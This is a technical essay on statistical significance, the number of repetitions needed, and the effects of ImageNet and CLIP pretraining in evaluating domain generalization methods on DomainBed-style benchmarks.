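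Whether ± means a standard deviation or a standard error can decide whether a difference is significant. Jin and colleagues report 49.4±0.6 for their method on TerraIncognita and 45.8±1.5 for the ERM they reran themselves. They say the ± is a standard deviation, so the standard errors are 0.35 and 0.87 and t is about 3.9, which is significant even after allowing for the unequal spreads. A reader who took the same numbers for standard errors would get a t of about 2.2 and conclude that the difference is not significant. Jin and colleagues also call 49.4% "significantly better" than the 48.6% of SagNet, the strongest baseline. SagNet's standard error, copied from DomainBed, is 1.0, which gives a t of only about 0.8. There is therefore some support for the gain over ERM but none for the claimed gain over SagNet.

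### Many comparisons at once

With a 5% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good methods gives a false positive. DomainBed compares 13 algorithms with ERM, which makes 52 comparisons on the four datasets here. If none of the 13 differed from ERM, we would still expect two or three "significant" results, and the chance of at least one would be 93% if the comparisons were independent. They aren't quite independent, because all 13 algorithms on a dataset are compared with the same ERM runs. If those runs happened to be poor, several algorithms would look good at once.

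Applying the formula to all 52 comparisons gives seven beyond the threshold of 2.78:

| Dataset | Better than ERM | Worse than ERM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | SagNet (2.8) | DANN (−4.2), CDANN (−3.1) |
| VLCS | none | none |
| OfficeHome | CORAL (5.2), SagNet (5.1), Mixup (3.8) | ARM (−4.0) |
| TerraIncognita | none | none |

CDANN is a variant of DANN that aligns the domains class by class, and ARM adjusts the network to each batch of test images. Seven differences are more than chance would usually produce, so some of them are probably real. SagNet's t value on PACS is so close to the threshold that rounding in the published figures could move it to either side.

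The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 52 comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.001, which corresponds to a t above about 8.7. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. None of the seven results remains significant after this correction. CORAL's result on OfficeHome has a p-value of 0.0066 and a t of 5.2, which is too low even when correcting for only the 13 comparisons on OfficeHome, where t would have to exceed about 6.0.

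This correction is strict, and with so few repetitions it would miss almost any real gain. CORAL's lead on OfficeHome is still the best-supported improvement on the four datasets, since it appeared in all four target domains. It also appeared under the other two selection methods, at 2.8 and 2.0 points, but this adds little evidence because all three methods choose from largely the same trained networks. A reader could reasonably believe that CORAL helps on OfficeHome, but it would be less reasonable to take the best of 52 results in another table and treat its p-value as if it came from the only test.

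### What DomainBed's significance statement covers

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that "no improvement over ERM is statistically significant" in a t-test at the 5% level. The sentence names no dataset and follows one about average performance, so it most likely refers to the average over all seven datasets. Papers that cite it for a single dataset probably overstate the finding, because on OfficeHome three algorithms beat ERM significantly without a correction.

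The published figures allow a rough check of the claim. CORAL has the highest average, 67.5% against 66.6% for ERM. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, the standard errors of the two averages are about 0.18 and 0.27, and t is 2.78, almost exactly the threshold. The figures are too rounded to show which side CORAL falls on. The claim is therefore only just compatible with the data, and it isn't strong evidence that CORAL and ERM are equally good.

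ERM's uncertainty on TerraIncognita accounts for most of the uncertainty in its seven-dataset average. Its standard error is 1.8 on TerraIncognita and at most 0.4 on each of the other six datasets. A difference between methods can therefore be clear on one benchmark but not in an average over several.

### How many repetitions a comparison needs

The number of repetitions depends on the standard deviation s of a single repetition and the true difference d to be detected. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each method needs about

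$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

repetitions. Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because s and d are squared, halving the difference quadruples the work.

For ERM on TerraIncognita, the standard deviation between repetitions (s) is about 3.1 points, so detecting a one-point gain takes about 156 repetitions per method. Each DomainBed repetition trains 80 networks (20 hyperparameter settings for each of 4 target domains), so one method needs 12,480 networks. Training them would take about three years on the GPU that Cha and colleagues used. Using one fixed setting instead of searching would cut this to 624 networks and under two months, but the result would apply only to that setting.

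Comparisons on a single domain are even harder. For camera location L100, ERM's standard error of 4.4 implies a standard deviation of 7.6, and detecting a one-point gain there would take more than 900 repetitions per method.

The estimate of 156 repetitions is uncertain because three repetitions measure a standard deviation only roughly. If run-to-run variation follows a normal distribution, three runs have a 22% chance (1 − e^(−1/4)) of giving a standard deviation less than half the true one. The 95% interval around the estimated standard deviation of 3.1 is 1.6 to about 20, so the number of repetitions needed could be anywhere from about 40 to about 6,000.

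Averaging the squared standard deviations of all fourteen algorithms in DomainBed can give a better estimate of the variation between runs. This assumes that the algorithms all vary about equally.

| Dataset | SD from ERM's three runs | SD pooled over fourteen algorithms | Repetitions to detect one point, ERM's SD | Repetitions to detect one point, pooled SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.35 | 1.1 | 2 | 20 |
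| VLCS | 0.7 | 0.9 | 8 | 12 |
| OfficeHome | 0.5 | 1.4 | 5 | 33 |
| TerraIncognita | 3.1 | 1.9 | 156 | 58 |

The pooled figures are more credible than ERM's own. ERM's three PACS runs happened to give very similar results, and their standard deviation alone would suggest that two repetitions are enough. Its TerraIncognita runs happened to give different results. The pooled figure for OfficeHome is probably too high, because IRM, a method that looks for features on which one classifier works in every source domain, has a standard error of 2.2 there and may be less stable than the other methods. Without IRM, the pooled standard deviation is 1.0 and 18 repetitions are needed.

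With three repetitions per method, a difference must be about three standard deviations for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Based on the pooled standard deviations, that is almost 6 points on TerraIncognita, more than 3 on PACS and 2.6 on VLCS. No algorithm in DomainBed differs from ERM by that much on TerraIncognita or VLCS, so the lack of significant results on those two datasets was close to guaranteed, whether or not any of the algorithms is better than ERM.

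Three repetitions are nevertheless the norm: Cha and colleagues, Cappio Borlino and colleagues, Song and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Rai and Kurmi all use three. The problem also affects other datasets. Bouthillier and colleagues compared the run-to-run variation in their experiments with published improvements on the same kinds of tasks, and found that the average improvement was about two standard deviations of a single run.

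### Small error bars as evidence of stability

Papers sometimes present a small ± as an advantage of the method. In DomainBed, the standard errors on PACS range from 0.2 to 1.0 across the fourteen algorithms, but this fivefold range is no evidence that any of them is more stable than another. Each standard error is estimated from three runs, and if all fourteen algorithms varied equally between runs, the largest estimate would typically be about seven times the smallest.

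Rai and Kurmi claim that adding a penalty to existing training methods reduces variance. The penalty applies to the network's attention, which is how strongly it weighs each part of an image. It reduces the difference between the network's features and those it would get from a deliberately uninformative attention pattern. Rai and Kurmi highlight that the standard deviation for GroupDRO, which gives more weight to source domains with a high loss, fell from 1.79 to 0.15 on VLCS, which they describe as a twelvefold reduction.

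If two methods vary equally, their standard deviations over three runs will differ by a factor of more than 4.4 in one comparison out of ten, and by a factor of twelve or more in about 1.4%. A twelvefold difference would be fairly strong evidence from a single comparison, but Rai and Kurmi picked this one out as one of the largest reductions among twenty pairs of standard deviations (five training methods on two datasets with two backbones). The other pairs don't show a consistent pattern. With a pretrained ResNet-50, the penalty lowered the standard deviation for all five methods on PACS and raised it for four of five on VLCS.

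### Pairing runs by seed

A comparison needs fewer repetitions if both methods share their random choices. In each repetition, both methods train on the same split with the same seed, and the split and seed change between repetitions. The test uses the difference between the two scores in each repetition. An unusually hard split lowers both scores, so its effect cancels in the difference.

How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the two methods' scores across repetitions. If both have standard deviation s, the difference between paired scores has the variance

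$$\text{Var}(A-B)=2s^2(1-\rho)$$

and the number of repetitions needed falls to 16s²(1 − ρ)/d². On TerraIncognita, with s at 3.1, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce 156 repetitions to 16. Whether methods correlate that strongly there is unknown.

With few repetitions, pairing can make a difference harder to detect. Three pairs give only three differences, which raises the threshold for t from 2.78 to 4.30. The smaller standard error makes up for this only if the correlation between the paired results is above about 0.6.

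Rai and Kurmi's supplement lists the score of every run, which makes it possible to see both effects. They trained four methods on PACS and VLCS, each with and without their penalty, using the same three seeds and a pretrained ResNet-50. These are the ERM results on PACS, averaged over the four targets:

| Seed | ERM | ERM with the penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.47% | 80.68% | 2.21 |
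| 1 | 78.07% | 81.03% | 2.96 |
| 2 | 80.82% | 82.70% | 1.88 |

Both versions scored well with seed 2. Scores vary by almost three points between seeds, but the gain from one version to the other varies by only about one. An unpaired test ignores the shared seeds and treats the six scores as separate experiments. The table compares the two tests for each training method on PACS.

| Method on PACS | Mean gain | SE, unpaired | SE, paired | t, unpaired (threshold 2.78) | t, paired (threshold 4.30) |
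|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.35 | 1.06 | 0.32 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| CORAL | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| GroupDRO | 1.51 | 1.58 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Mixup | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Pairing turns the ERM result from inconclusive into significant. It cuts the standard error for Mixup to about a quarter, but three pairs are too few to pass the threshold. For CORAL, pairing made things slightly worse, because the seed that was best with the penalty was the worst without it. This could easily be chance with three seeds, but it shows that a shared seed doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. Two methods that start from the same seed also draw different random numbers once one of them uses an extra one, and after that they may share little more than the data split.

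DomainBed's repetitions are already partly paired, since all methods in a repetition use the same splits. The published tables give only means and standard errors, so readers can't compare methods within a repetition. Publishing the score of each repetition, as Rai and Kurmi did, takes half a page.

### Are the twelve pairs independent?

Rai and Kurmi pooled the four methods and three seeds into twelve pairs per dataset. The penalty raised accuracy in 10 of 12 pairs on PACS and in all 12 on VLCS. The mean gain was 1.38 points on PACS (paired t-test, p = 0.0009) and 1.66 points on VLCS (p = 0.0002).

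The t-test assumes that the twelve gains are independent, which is doubtful for two reasons. The four methods use the same seeds, so if a seed's random choices favoured the penalty, they probably did so for several methods. The gains also cluster by method. On VLCS, the three gains for ERM are all at least 2.8 points, while the other nine are all below 1.9. The second and third ERM runs therefore add less information than two new methods would.

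A more cautious analysis first averages related gains. It can average over the four methods, leaving one gain per seed, to test whether these methods would gain again with new seeds. To test whether a fifth method would also gain, it can average over seeds instead, leaving one gain per method.

| Unit of analysis | Number of values | p on PACS | p on VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| every pair, as published | 12 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
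| one average per seed | 3 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| one average per method | 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

All of these are still at or below 0.05, so the penalty probably helps in their setup. But the evidence is weaker than the published p-values suggest, especially for the claim that the penalty would help other training methods.

Pairing also can't fix a weak baseline. Rai and Kurmi's ERM averages 79.1% on PACS, 6.4 points below DomainBed's, and reaches 81.5% with the penalty. A gain that is consistent across seeds may still disappear when someone tunes the baseline properly, because all the pairs share the same untuned settings. Adding seeds doesn't remove this problem, which corresponds to the second term in Bouthillier and colleagues' formula.

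### Counting wins instead of averaging gains

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend comparing two methods by how often one beats the other. They run methods A and B on the same k data splits and calculate the share on which A scores higher. They call A better if this share is clearly above 0.5, so that chance can't explain it, and could plausibly be above 0.75, so that the advantage is large enough to matter. They judge both conditions with a bootstrap interval, which they get by repeatedly resampling the pairs of scores and recalculating the share.

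They tested the criterion in simulations with 50 splits, where they knew which method was really better:

| Criterion | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| difference between averages above a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| share of wins | about 5% | about 30% |

The threshold in the second row was the size of a typical published improvement. It misses so many real gains because it does not change with the number of runs. A t-test avoids this by adjusting its threshold to the number of runs and the variation between them.

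The penalty won 10 of 12 pairs on PACS, which passes by the share of wins. That share is 0.83, with a bootstrap interval from about 0.58 to 1, although this again treats the pairs as independent. On VLCS the penalty won every pair, so every resample also contains only wins, and the resulting interval has no width and doesn't measure the uncertainty.

Requiring a method to beat ERM in every pair of runs doesn't help much with only three pairs, because a method exactly as good as ERM would still pass this test with probability one in eight. If all 13 of the other methods in DomainBed were exactly as good as ERM, we would expect one or two of them to pass on a given dataset by chance.

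## How pretraining changes what the scores mean

On PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, most of a method's score now comes from its backbone's pretraining. Repeated runs can show whether one method beats another when both start from the same backbone, but not how much pretraining contributes to either score.

### Backbone size and type

In DomainBed, ERM with a ResNet-18 scores 79.1% on PACS, 60.0% on OfficeHome and 40.0% on TerraIncognita. With a ResNet-50 it scores 85.5%, 66.5% and 46.1%, so the larger network adds more than six points on each. With the backbone held fixed, no algorithm in DomainBed beats ERM on PACS by more than 0.8 points.

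Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz deliberately used a larger network than the ResNet-18 used in most earlier work on PACS and VLCS. They named the larger network as one of four likely reasons why their ERM beat every published result, along with stronger image augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more training data. They added that some rival methods might beat ERM with the same improvements. An older method's published score is therefore a weak comparison with DomainBed's ERM unless both used the same ResNet.

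How the backbone was pretrained can matter more than its size. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* compares several backbones on OfficeHome. Some were pretrained on ImageNet's images and labels (supervised), and others on the images alone (self-supervised), for example by learning to give two altered copies of an image similar features.

| Backbone | Pretraining | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
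|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | supervised | 62.3% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50 | self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50 | self-supervised (SimCLR) | 11.8% | 34.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | supervised | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | self-supervised (MoCo-v3) | 61.0% | 68.0% |

With all layers trained, three ResNet-50s that differ only in their pretraining have scores ranging from 34.2% to 65.5%. A paper that gives the backbone only as "ResNet-50" therefore omits the pretraining, which changed the score by up to 31 points here.

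Scores are much lower without pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, using the weight averaging of Arpit and colleagues, and it scored 36.3% on PACS, 55.2% on VLCS, 17.2% on OfficeHome and 23.8% on TerraIncognita. Arpit and colleagues used the same method and architecture but started from ImageNet weights, and got 87.5%, 78.2%, 70.6% and 50.3%. The VLCS score from random weights is only 7.5 points higher than the score from always answering "person". A longer run might do somewhat better, but these datasets are small for training a network of that size from scratch.

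### What ImageNet already taught the network

ImageNet pretraining helps some target domains far more than others, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol* treats this as a leak of test information. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet has learned from more than a million labelled images, nearly all photographs, so it may do well on a target domain of photographs without learning much from the source domains.

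To test this, the paper compares two ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM. Linear probing trains only the new final layer, so the result depends heavily on ImageNet, while fine-tuning trains every layer and learns more from the source domains. With enough data, fine-tuning should score higher. The paper also measures how far each domain is from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of a standard network's features on two sets of images. A low FID means the sets are similar.

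| Target domain | FID to ImageNet | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, real-world | 57.0 | 79.7% | 75.7% | +4.0 |
| OfficeHome, art | 62.2 | 64.0% | 61.1% | +2.9 |
| OfficeHome, product | 78.3 | 77.7% | 73.9% | +3.8 |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 92.3 | 50.3% | 51.1% | −0.8 |
| PACS, art painting | 128.1 | 71.8% | 86.1% | −14.3 |
| PACS, cartoon | 148.5 | 53.8% | 80.4% | −26.6 |
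| PACS, sketch | 209.7 | 45.9% | 77.1% | −31.2 |

Fine-tuning helps more the further a domain is from ImageNet, except that it helps OfficeHome's art and product images about equally. On PACS photos, linear probing and fine-tuning scored about the same (97.7% and 97.4%). On VLCS, linear probing scored 3.7 points higher than fine-tuning on PASCAL VOC but 8.2 points lower on LabelMe, though both consist of photographs. ImageNet's pictures mostly show one central object, so pretraining on them may not prepare a model well for LabelMe's street scenes.

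In another test, the paper divides the network into four blocks and freezes the first one, two or three during training. Accuracy on PASCAL VOC and on OfficeHome's art and real-world images rose as more blocks were frozen.

I think these results are good evidence that the backbone accounts for most of the performance on photographic targets, and weaker evidence of a leak.

It doesn't show that ImageNet contains any of the test images. Ananya Kumar and colleagues, whose theory the paper cites, showed that fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features and then perform worse than linear probing when the shift is strong. That could happen whether the features are good because ImageNet resembles the target or because ImageNet is large and varied.

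### A stricter protocol and a different ranking

One of the paper's two proposals is to compare methods starting from self-supervised weights, or from random weights where the dataset is large enough. The paper's main evidence is that linear probing no longer beats fine-tuning when the backbone was pretrained without labels, whereas changing the backbone's size does not have this effect. A simpler explanation is that self-supervised features are often hard to use without further training (SimCLR's linear probe gets 11.8% on OfficeHome), so fine-tuning would do better there however closely ImageNet resembled the target.

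The other proposal is to test each trained model on several target domains, which makes it harder to tune the model to one of them. The paper measures the leak as the gain from oracle selection over training-domain validation. With three target domains instead of one, this gain fell from 0.82 to 0.53 points on one half of DomainNet and from 1.26 to 0.72 on one half of NICO++. Datasets with four domains have too few for this, since holding out two would leave only two for training. The paper therefore keeps leave-one-domain-out evaluation for PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. It drops TerraIncognita because its scores fluctuate too much.

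The paper then ranks ten methods by average accuracy on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet. The table shows six of them, with each method's average in brackets.

| Method | Supervised ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1st (72.9%) | 1st (69.0%) | 1st (73.8%) |
| CORAL | 2nd (70.9%) | 3rd (67.8%) | 3rd (71.9%) |
| Fishr | 3rd (70.2%) | 8th (65.4%) | 6th (71.8%) |
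| SagNet | 4th (70.2%) | 9th (65.2%) | 9th (71.2%) |
| ERM | 6th (69.6%) | 6th (65.7%) | 5th (71.8%) |
| RSC | 7th (69.0%) | 2nd (67.9%) | 2nd (72.0%) |

Fishr matches the variance of the training gradients across domains, and RSC mutes the features that contribute most to each prediction. The paper concludes that the usual protocol may rank methods wrongly. SWAD's first place on every backbone is solid, but much of the remaining order could be noise, since only 0.8 points separate second place from ninth with the MoCo-v3 transformer. The supervised column also comes from older published runs with larger hyperparameter searches, so pretraining isn't the only difference between the results.

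The paper also reports that rankings from self-supervised weights agree better with rankings from random weights (rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60) than rankings from supervised weights do (0.26). With ten methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these three is significant.

CORAL's result on OfficeHome depends more clearly on the backbone. CORAL beat ERM there by 2.2 points in DomainBed, the benchmark's best-supported gain. The lead grows to 5.3 points with MoCo-v2 weights, but CORAL trails ERM by 0.2 points with the MoCo-v3 transformer and by 1.8 points in Teterwak and colleagues' runs with an image-text backbone.

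### Image-text models and zero-shot accuracy

An image-text model learns from images paired with captions instead of class labels. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Its image and text encoders map an image and a matching caption to similar vectors.

Such a model can classify images without any training on the benchmark. As Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization*, set out, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a horse", and the probability of class k for image I is

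$$p(k\mid I)=\frac{\exp\big(s(I,k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(s(I,j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here s(I, k) is the same image-caption similarity as in the label check on VLCS. The constant τ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best match, but doesn't change which class is most probable. The model's zero-shot accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly in this way.

The table compares zero-shot scores with DomainBed's ERM. Teterwak and colleagues used OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, with weights trained on the public web collection LAION-400M. The other zero-shot scores are for OpenAI's CLIP and come from *SHED* (Gan and Wei, 2026) and *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The second paper did not test TerraIncognita.

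| Model | Source of the scores | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ImageNet ResNet-50 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, zero-shot | Chen and colleagues | 90.6% | 76.0% | 68.6% | not tested |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | Gan and Wei | 96.2% | 81.7% | 82.0% | 33.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | Teterwak and colleagues | 97.0% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 33.2% |
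| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | Chen and colleagues | 98.5% | 82.4% | 86.9% | not tested |

On PACS, OpenCLIP scores 11.5 points higher than a ResNet-50 trained on three of the four domains, even though OpenCLIP was not trained on the PACS training set. On TerraIncognita, it scores 12.9 points lower than the ResNet-50. Camera-trap frames are probably rare among captioned web images, and one of the ten classes is "empty", for which the usual caption makes little sense.

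Zero-shot accuracy also depends on the wording of the caption. Chen and colleagues replaced the usual template with "a random style of a [class]". This raised the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 on PACS from 90.6% to 93.5%, but lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 on VLCS from 82.8% to 70.3%, probably because every VLCS image is a photo. A zero-shot score reported without its caption template is therefore incomplete.

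### When training on the benchmark lowers the score

Training an image-text model further on the source domains can lower its score. The table shows two sets of ERM results for a ViT-B/16 backbone, with the change from the same paper's zero-shot score in brackets.

| ERM fine-tuning | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teterwak and colleagues | 85.2% (−11.8) | 77.9% (−4.5) | 75.0% (−10.4) | 39.0% (+5.8) |
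| Gan and Wei | 96.1% (−0.1) | 83.0% (+1.3) | 83.3% (+1.3) | 60.9% (+27.5) |

The two papers describe the same method on the same architecture, yet their ERM scores differ by 10.9 points on PACS and 21.9 on TerraIncognita. The pretrained weights differ, but their zero-shot scores are close, so the training recipe is the likelier cause. Teterwak and colleagues used DomainBed's default learning rate, which suits a ResNet-50 and may be too high for CLIP. Gan and Wei keep the text encoder frozen and still classify images by comparing them with captions, which may preserve what the model learned in pretraining. *ERM++* also supports this explanation. Its more careful recipe improved ERM by over 5% with a ResNet-50 and by over 15% with a ViT-B/16, averaged over five datasets.

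A weak ERM baseline makes any method that stays close to the pretrained weights look good. In Teterwak and colleagues' runs, VL2V-SD scored 96.9% on PACS, 11.7 points above their ERM but 0.1 below the zero-shot score of the model it started from. For an image-text backbone, the zero-shot score is a more informative baseline than ERM on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome.

### Well-aligned and poorly aligned images

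Teterwak and colleagues wanted to know which images the pretrained model had already learned. They reused the alignment score from their label check, which measures how well an image matches the caption for its correct class before any training on the benchmark. Their Alignment Hypothesis is that a method will do well on an image after fine-tuning if and only if this score was high.

They used the score to divide each dataset:

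- They left out images below 0.15, as in the label check.
- They also discarded images above 0.4, which often contain the class name as written text.
- Of the rest, images above 0.21 count as well aligned and the others as poorly aligned.

The paper trains every method on the full source domains and splits only the test images, into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups. It divides them at an alignment score of 0.21 because accuracy begins to climb there, and describes this choice as somewhat subjective. The table gives accuracy on the well-aligned images first, then on the poorly aligned ones. The average also includes DomainNet.

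| Model (OpenCLIP ViT-B/16) | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 98.5 / 81.4 | 95.9 / 80.2 | 88.9 / 48.1 | 36.8 / 4.5 | 79.0 / 48.1 |
| ERM | 87.1 / 76.9 | 85.3 / 76.4 | 78.1 / 42.9 | 42.0 / 16.5 | 71.1 / 47.0 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 98.1 / 87.8 | 91.0 / 80.3 | 90.7 / 60.0 | 62.6 / 24.9 | 84.1 / 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 97.7 / 87.2 | 92.5 / 80.7 | 90.9 / 63.9 | 63.5 / 19.9 | 84.7 / 57.1 |
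| Trained on all four domains | 97.8 / 92.9 | 93.8 / 92.4 | 88.5 / 61.9 | 93.4 / 83.2 | 91.0 / 75.8 |

MIRO keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, and CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The last row is a reference model trained on 80% of every domain, including the target. CLIPood scores an average of 84.7% on well-aligned images and 57.1% on poorly aligned ones, where it does no better than a combination of two older methods. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn little new from the source domains.

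In their counts for PACS, CLIPood corrected 70 of the zero-shot model's mistakes among 8,621 well-aligned images and introduced 179 new ones. Among 1,065 poorly aligned images, it corrected 62 and introduced 15. Overall, CLIPood made 62 more errors after fine-tuning on three PACS domains than the zero-shot model did.

The conclusion holds better for some datasets than for others. A low score on poorly aligned images shows a failure to generalize only if a reference model that has seen the target domain does much better. On those images, the reference model beats the best method in the table by 58 points on TerraIncognita and by about 12 on VLCS. On OfficeHome, CLIPood beats the reference model on poorly aligned images, so these images are hard or wrongly labelled. TerraIncognita also contradicts the "if" half of the hypothesis, since CLIPood is 30 points behind the reference model even on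 well-aligned images there. This may be partly because the alignment score ignores the other classes. An image of a coyote can match "a photo of a coyote" fairly well but match "a photo of a dog" better.

A few classes also dominate the poorly aligned subsets. In PACS and VLCS most of these images show people, and in OfficeHome many show markers and toys. A method could score higher on the poorly aligned PACS images mainly by getting better at recognizing people.

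### Similar images, similar styles

An earlier explanation for CLIP's accuracy was that its training data contain images very like the test images. Teterwak and colleagues also tested this, by finding the most similar image in LAION-400M for each test image and splitting the datasets at a similarity of 0.86. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a fine-tuned model was on the high-scoring part of each split.

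| Split by | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| similarity to the nearest pretraining image | 1.6 | −2.6 | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| alignment with the correct caption (CLIPood) | 10.5 | 11.8 | 27.0 | 43.6 |

The alignment score predicts accuracy much better than the similarity score, even though Teterwak and colleagues found exact copies of some test images in LAION-400M. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the alignment score uses the correct label. A near-copy in the pretraining data may also have a caption that doesn't mention the object, so the model learns little from it that helps with the label.

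Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) tested what happens when the pretraining data contains no drawings, which neither split shows. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and used them to build classifiers strict enough to be right about 98% of the time. They found that at least 7.9% of the images in a version of LAION without near-duplicates, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet's training set.

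They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on cleaned versions of ImageNet-style test sets and DomainNet:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

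Replacing 13 million training photos with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The model trained only on natural images still recognised some drawings, so some ability did transfer between styles, but less than you would expect from CLIP's usual scores. This shortfall was about the same at every training size from 4 to 57 million images.

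This is stronger evidence than a correlation because Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed only the training data. Earlier work had removed near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that it still generalized well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't test on PACS or OfficeHome, but the paintings, cartoons, sketches and clip art in those benchmarks are renditions too, so the result very likely applies to them. It doesn't directly apply to VLCS or TerraIncognita, which contain only photographs.

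### Does exposure spoil the test?

CLIP's PACS score doesn't measure domain generalization, if that means doing well on a domain the model has never seen. CLIP was pretrained on millions of drawings, and its 97% accuracy mainly reflects what it learned from them. Pretraining also makes methods harder to compare, because a method can score higher by changing the pretrained weights less, without learning anything from the source domains that carries over to the target.

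In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add that the standard benchmarks are now too easy to expose this. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, ranked by how far their images and class names were from ImageNet's. Fine-tuning helped less on more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. They also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet's styles. Its accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but its average on the 33 datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%, so the method removes a good deal more than the intended styles.

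The opposing view is that learning from a wide range of images is a legitimate way to generalize, and the one that works. Someone who needs a classifier for sketches would start from the strongest pretrained model available, so on this view a benchmark that forbids this tests a situation nobody faces. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly wrote in 2020 that limiting modern techniques lets experiments run on fewer resources but makes them less realistic. ImageNet pretraining also exposes models to images from outside the benchmark, and the field has accepted it since PACS was introduced.

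*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol* recommends the strongest weights for anyone who wants the best test accuracy, and weights with less exposure for anyone comparing how well methods generalize from the source domains. That seems right, because it is fair to say that a CLIP model labels 97% of PACS correctly, whatever it was pretrained on, but a claim that a training method generalizes to unseen styles needs either a backbone that wasn't pretrained on those styles or a clear gain over the zero-shot score. However, a method that wins with weak weights may lose with strong ones, as CORAL did on OfficeHome, so results under the stricter protocol may be of little use to people who deploy the strong models.

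### The newest scores and the room left

In May 2026, Gan and Wei reported 97.6% on PACS, 85.4% on VLCS, 87.7% on OfficeHome and 62.5% on TerraIncognita with a CLIP ViT-B/16. Their method, SHED, subtracts each domain's average image vector before it compares images with captions. In their table, a 2025 method, Diverse Text Prompts, scores higher on TerraIncognita, at 63.3%, although they write that SHED beats all competing methods on every benchmark.

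In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported 97.3%, 84.3% and 84.7% on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome with the same backbone and no source images. Their method, DoP, uses only text to learn vectors that represent styles, then adjusts the best-matching vector to each test image. It therefore uses unlabelled target images, one at a time, which ordinary domain generalization doesn't allow. Without source domains there is also no validation set, and Chen and colleagues appear to have chosen settings such as the number of styles by accuracy on the benchmarks themselves.

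The next table compares the highest ViT-B/16 scores in these papers with OpenCLIP's zero-shot score and the score of the reference model trained on all four domains.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Highest score | Trained on all four domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 97.0% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| VLCS | 82.4% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| OfficeHome | 85.4% | 88.3% | 86.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 33.2% | 63.3% | 92.4% |

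Accuracy on PACS is close to its ceiling. Gan and Wei's lead over CLIPood is 0.3 points, or about 30 images in the whole dataset. With a CLIP ViT-B/16, Chen and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracies of 99.9% on photos, 98.8% on cartoons, 96.8% on paintings and 88.3% on sketches. Sketches account for over 70% of the remaining error, so with this backbone, an improvement on PACS now almost always comes from sketches.

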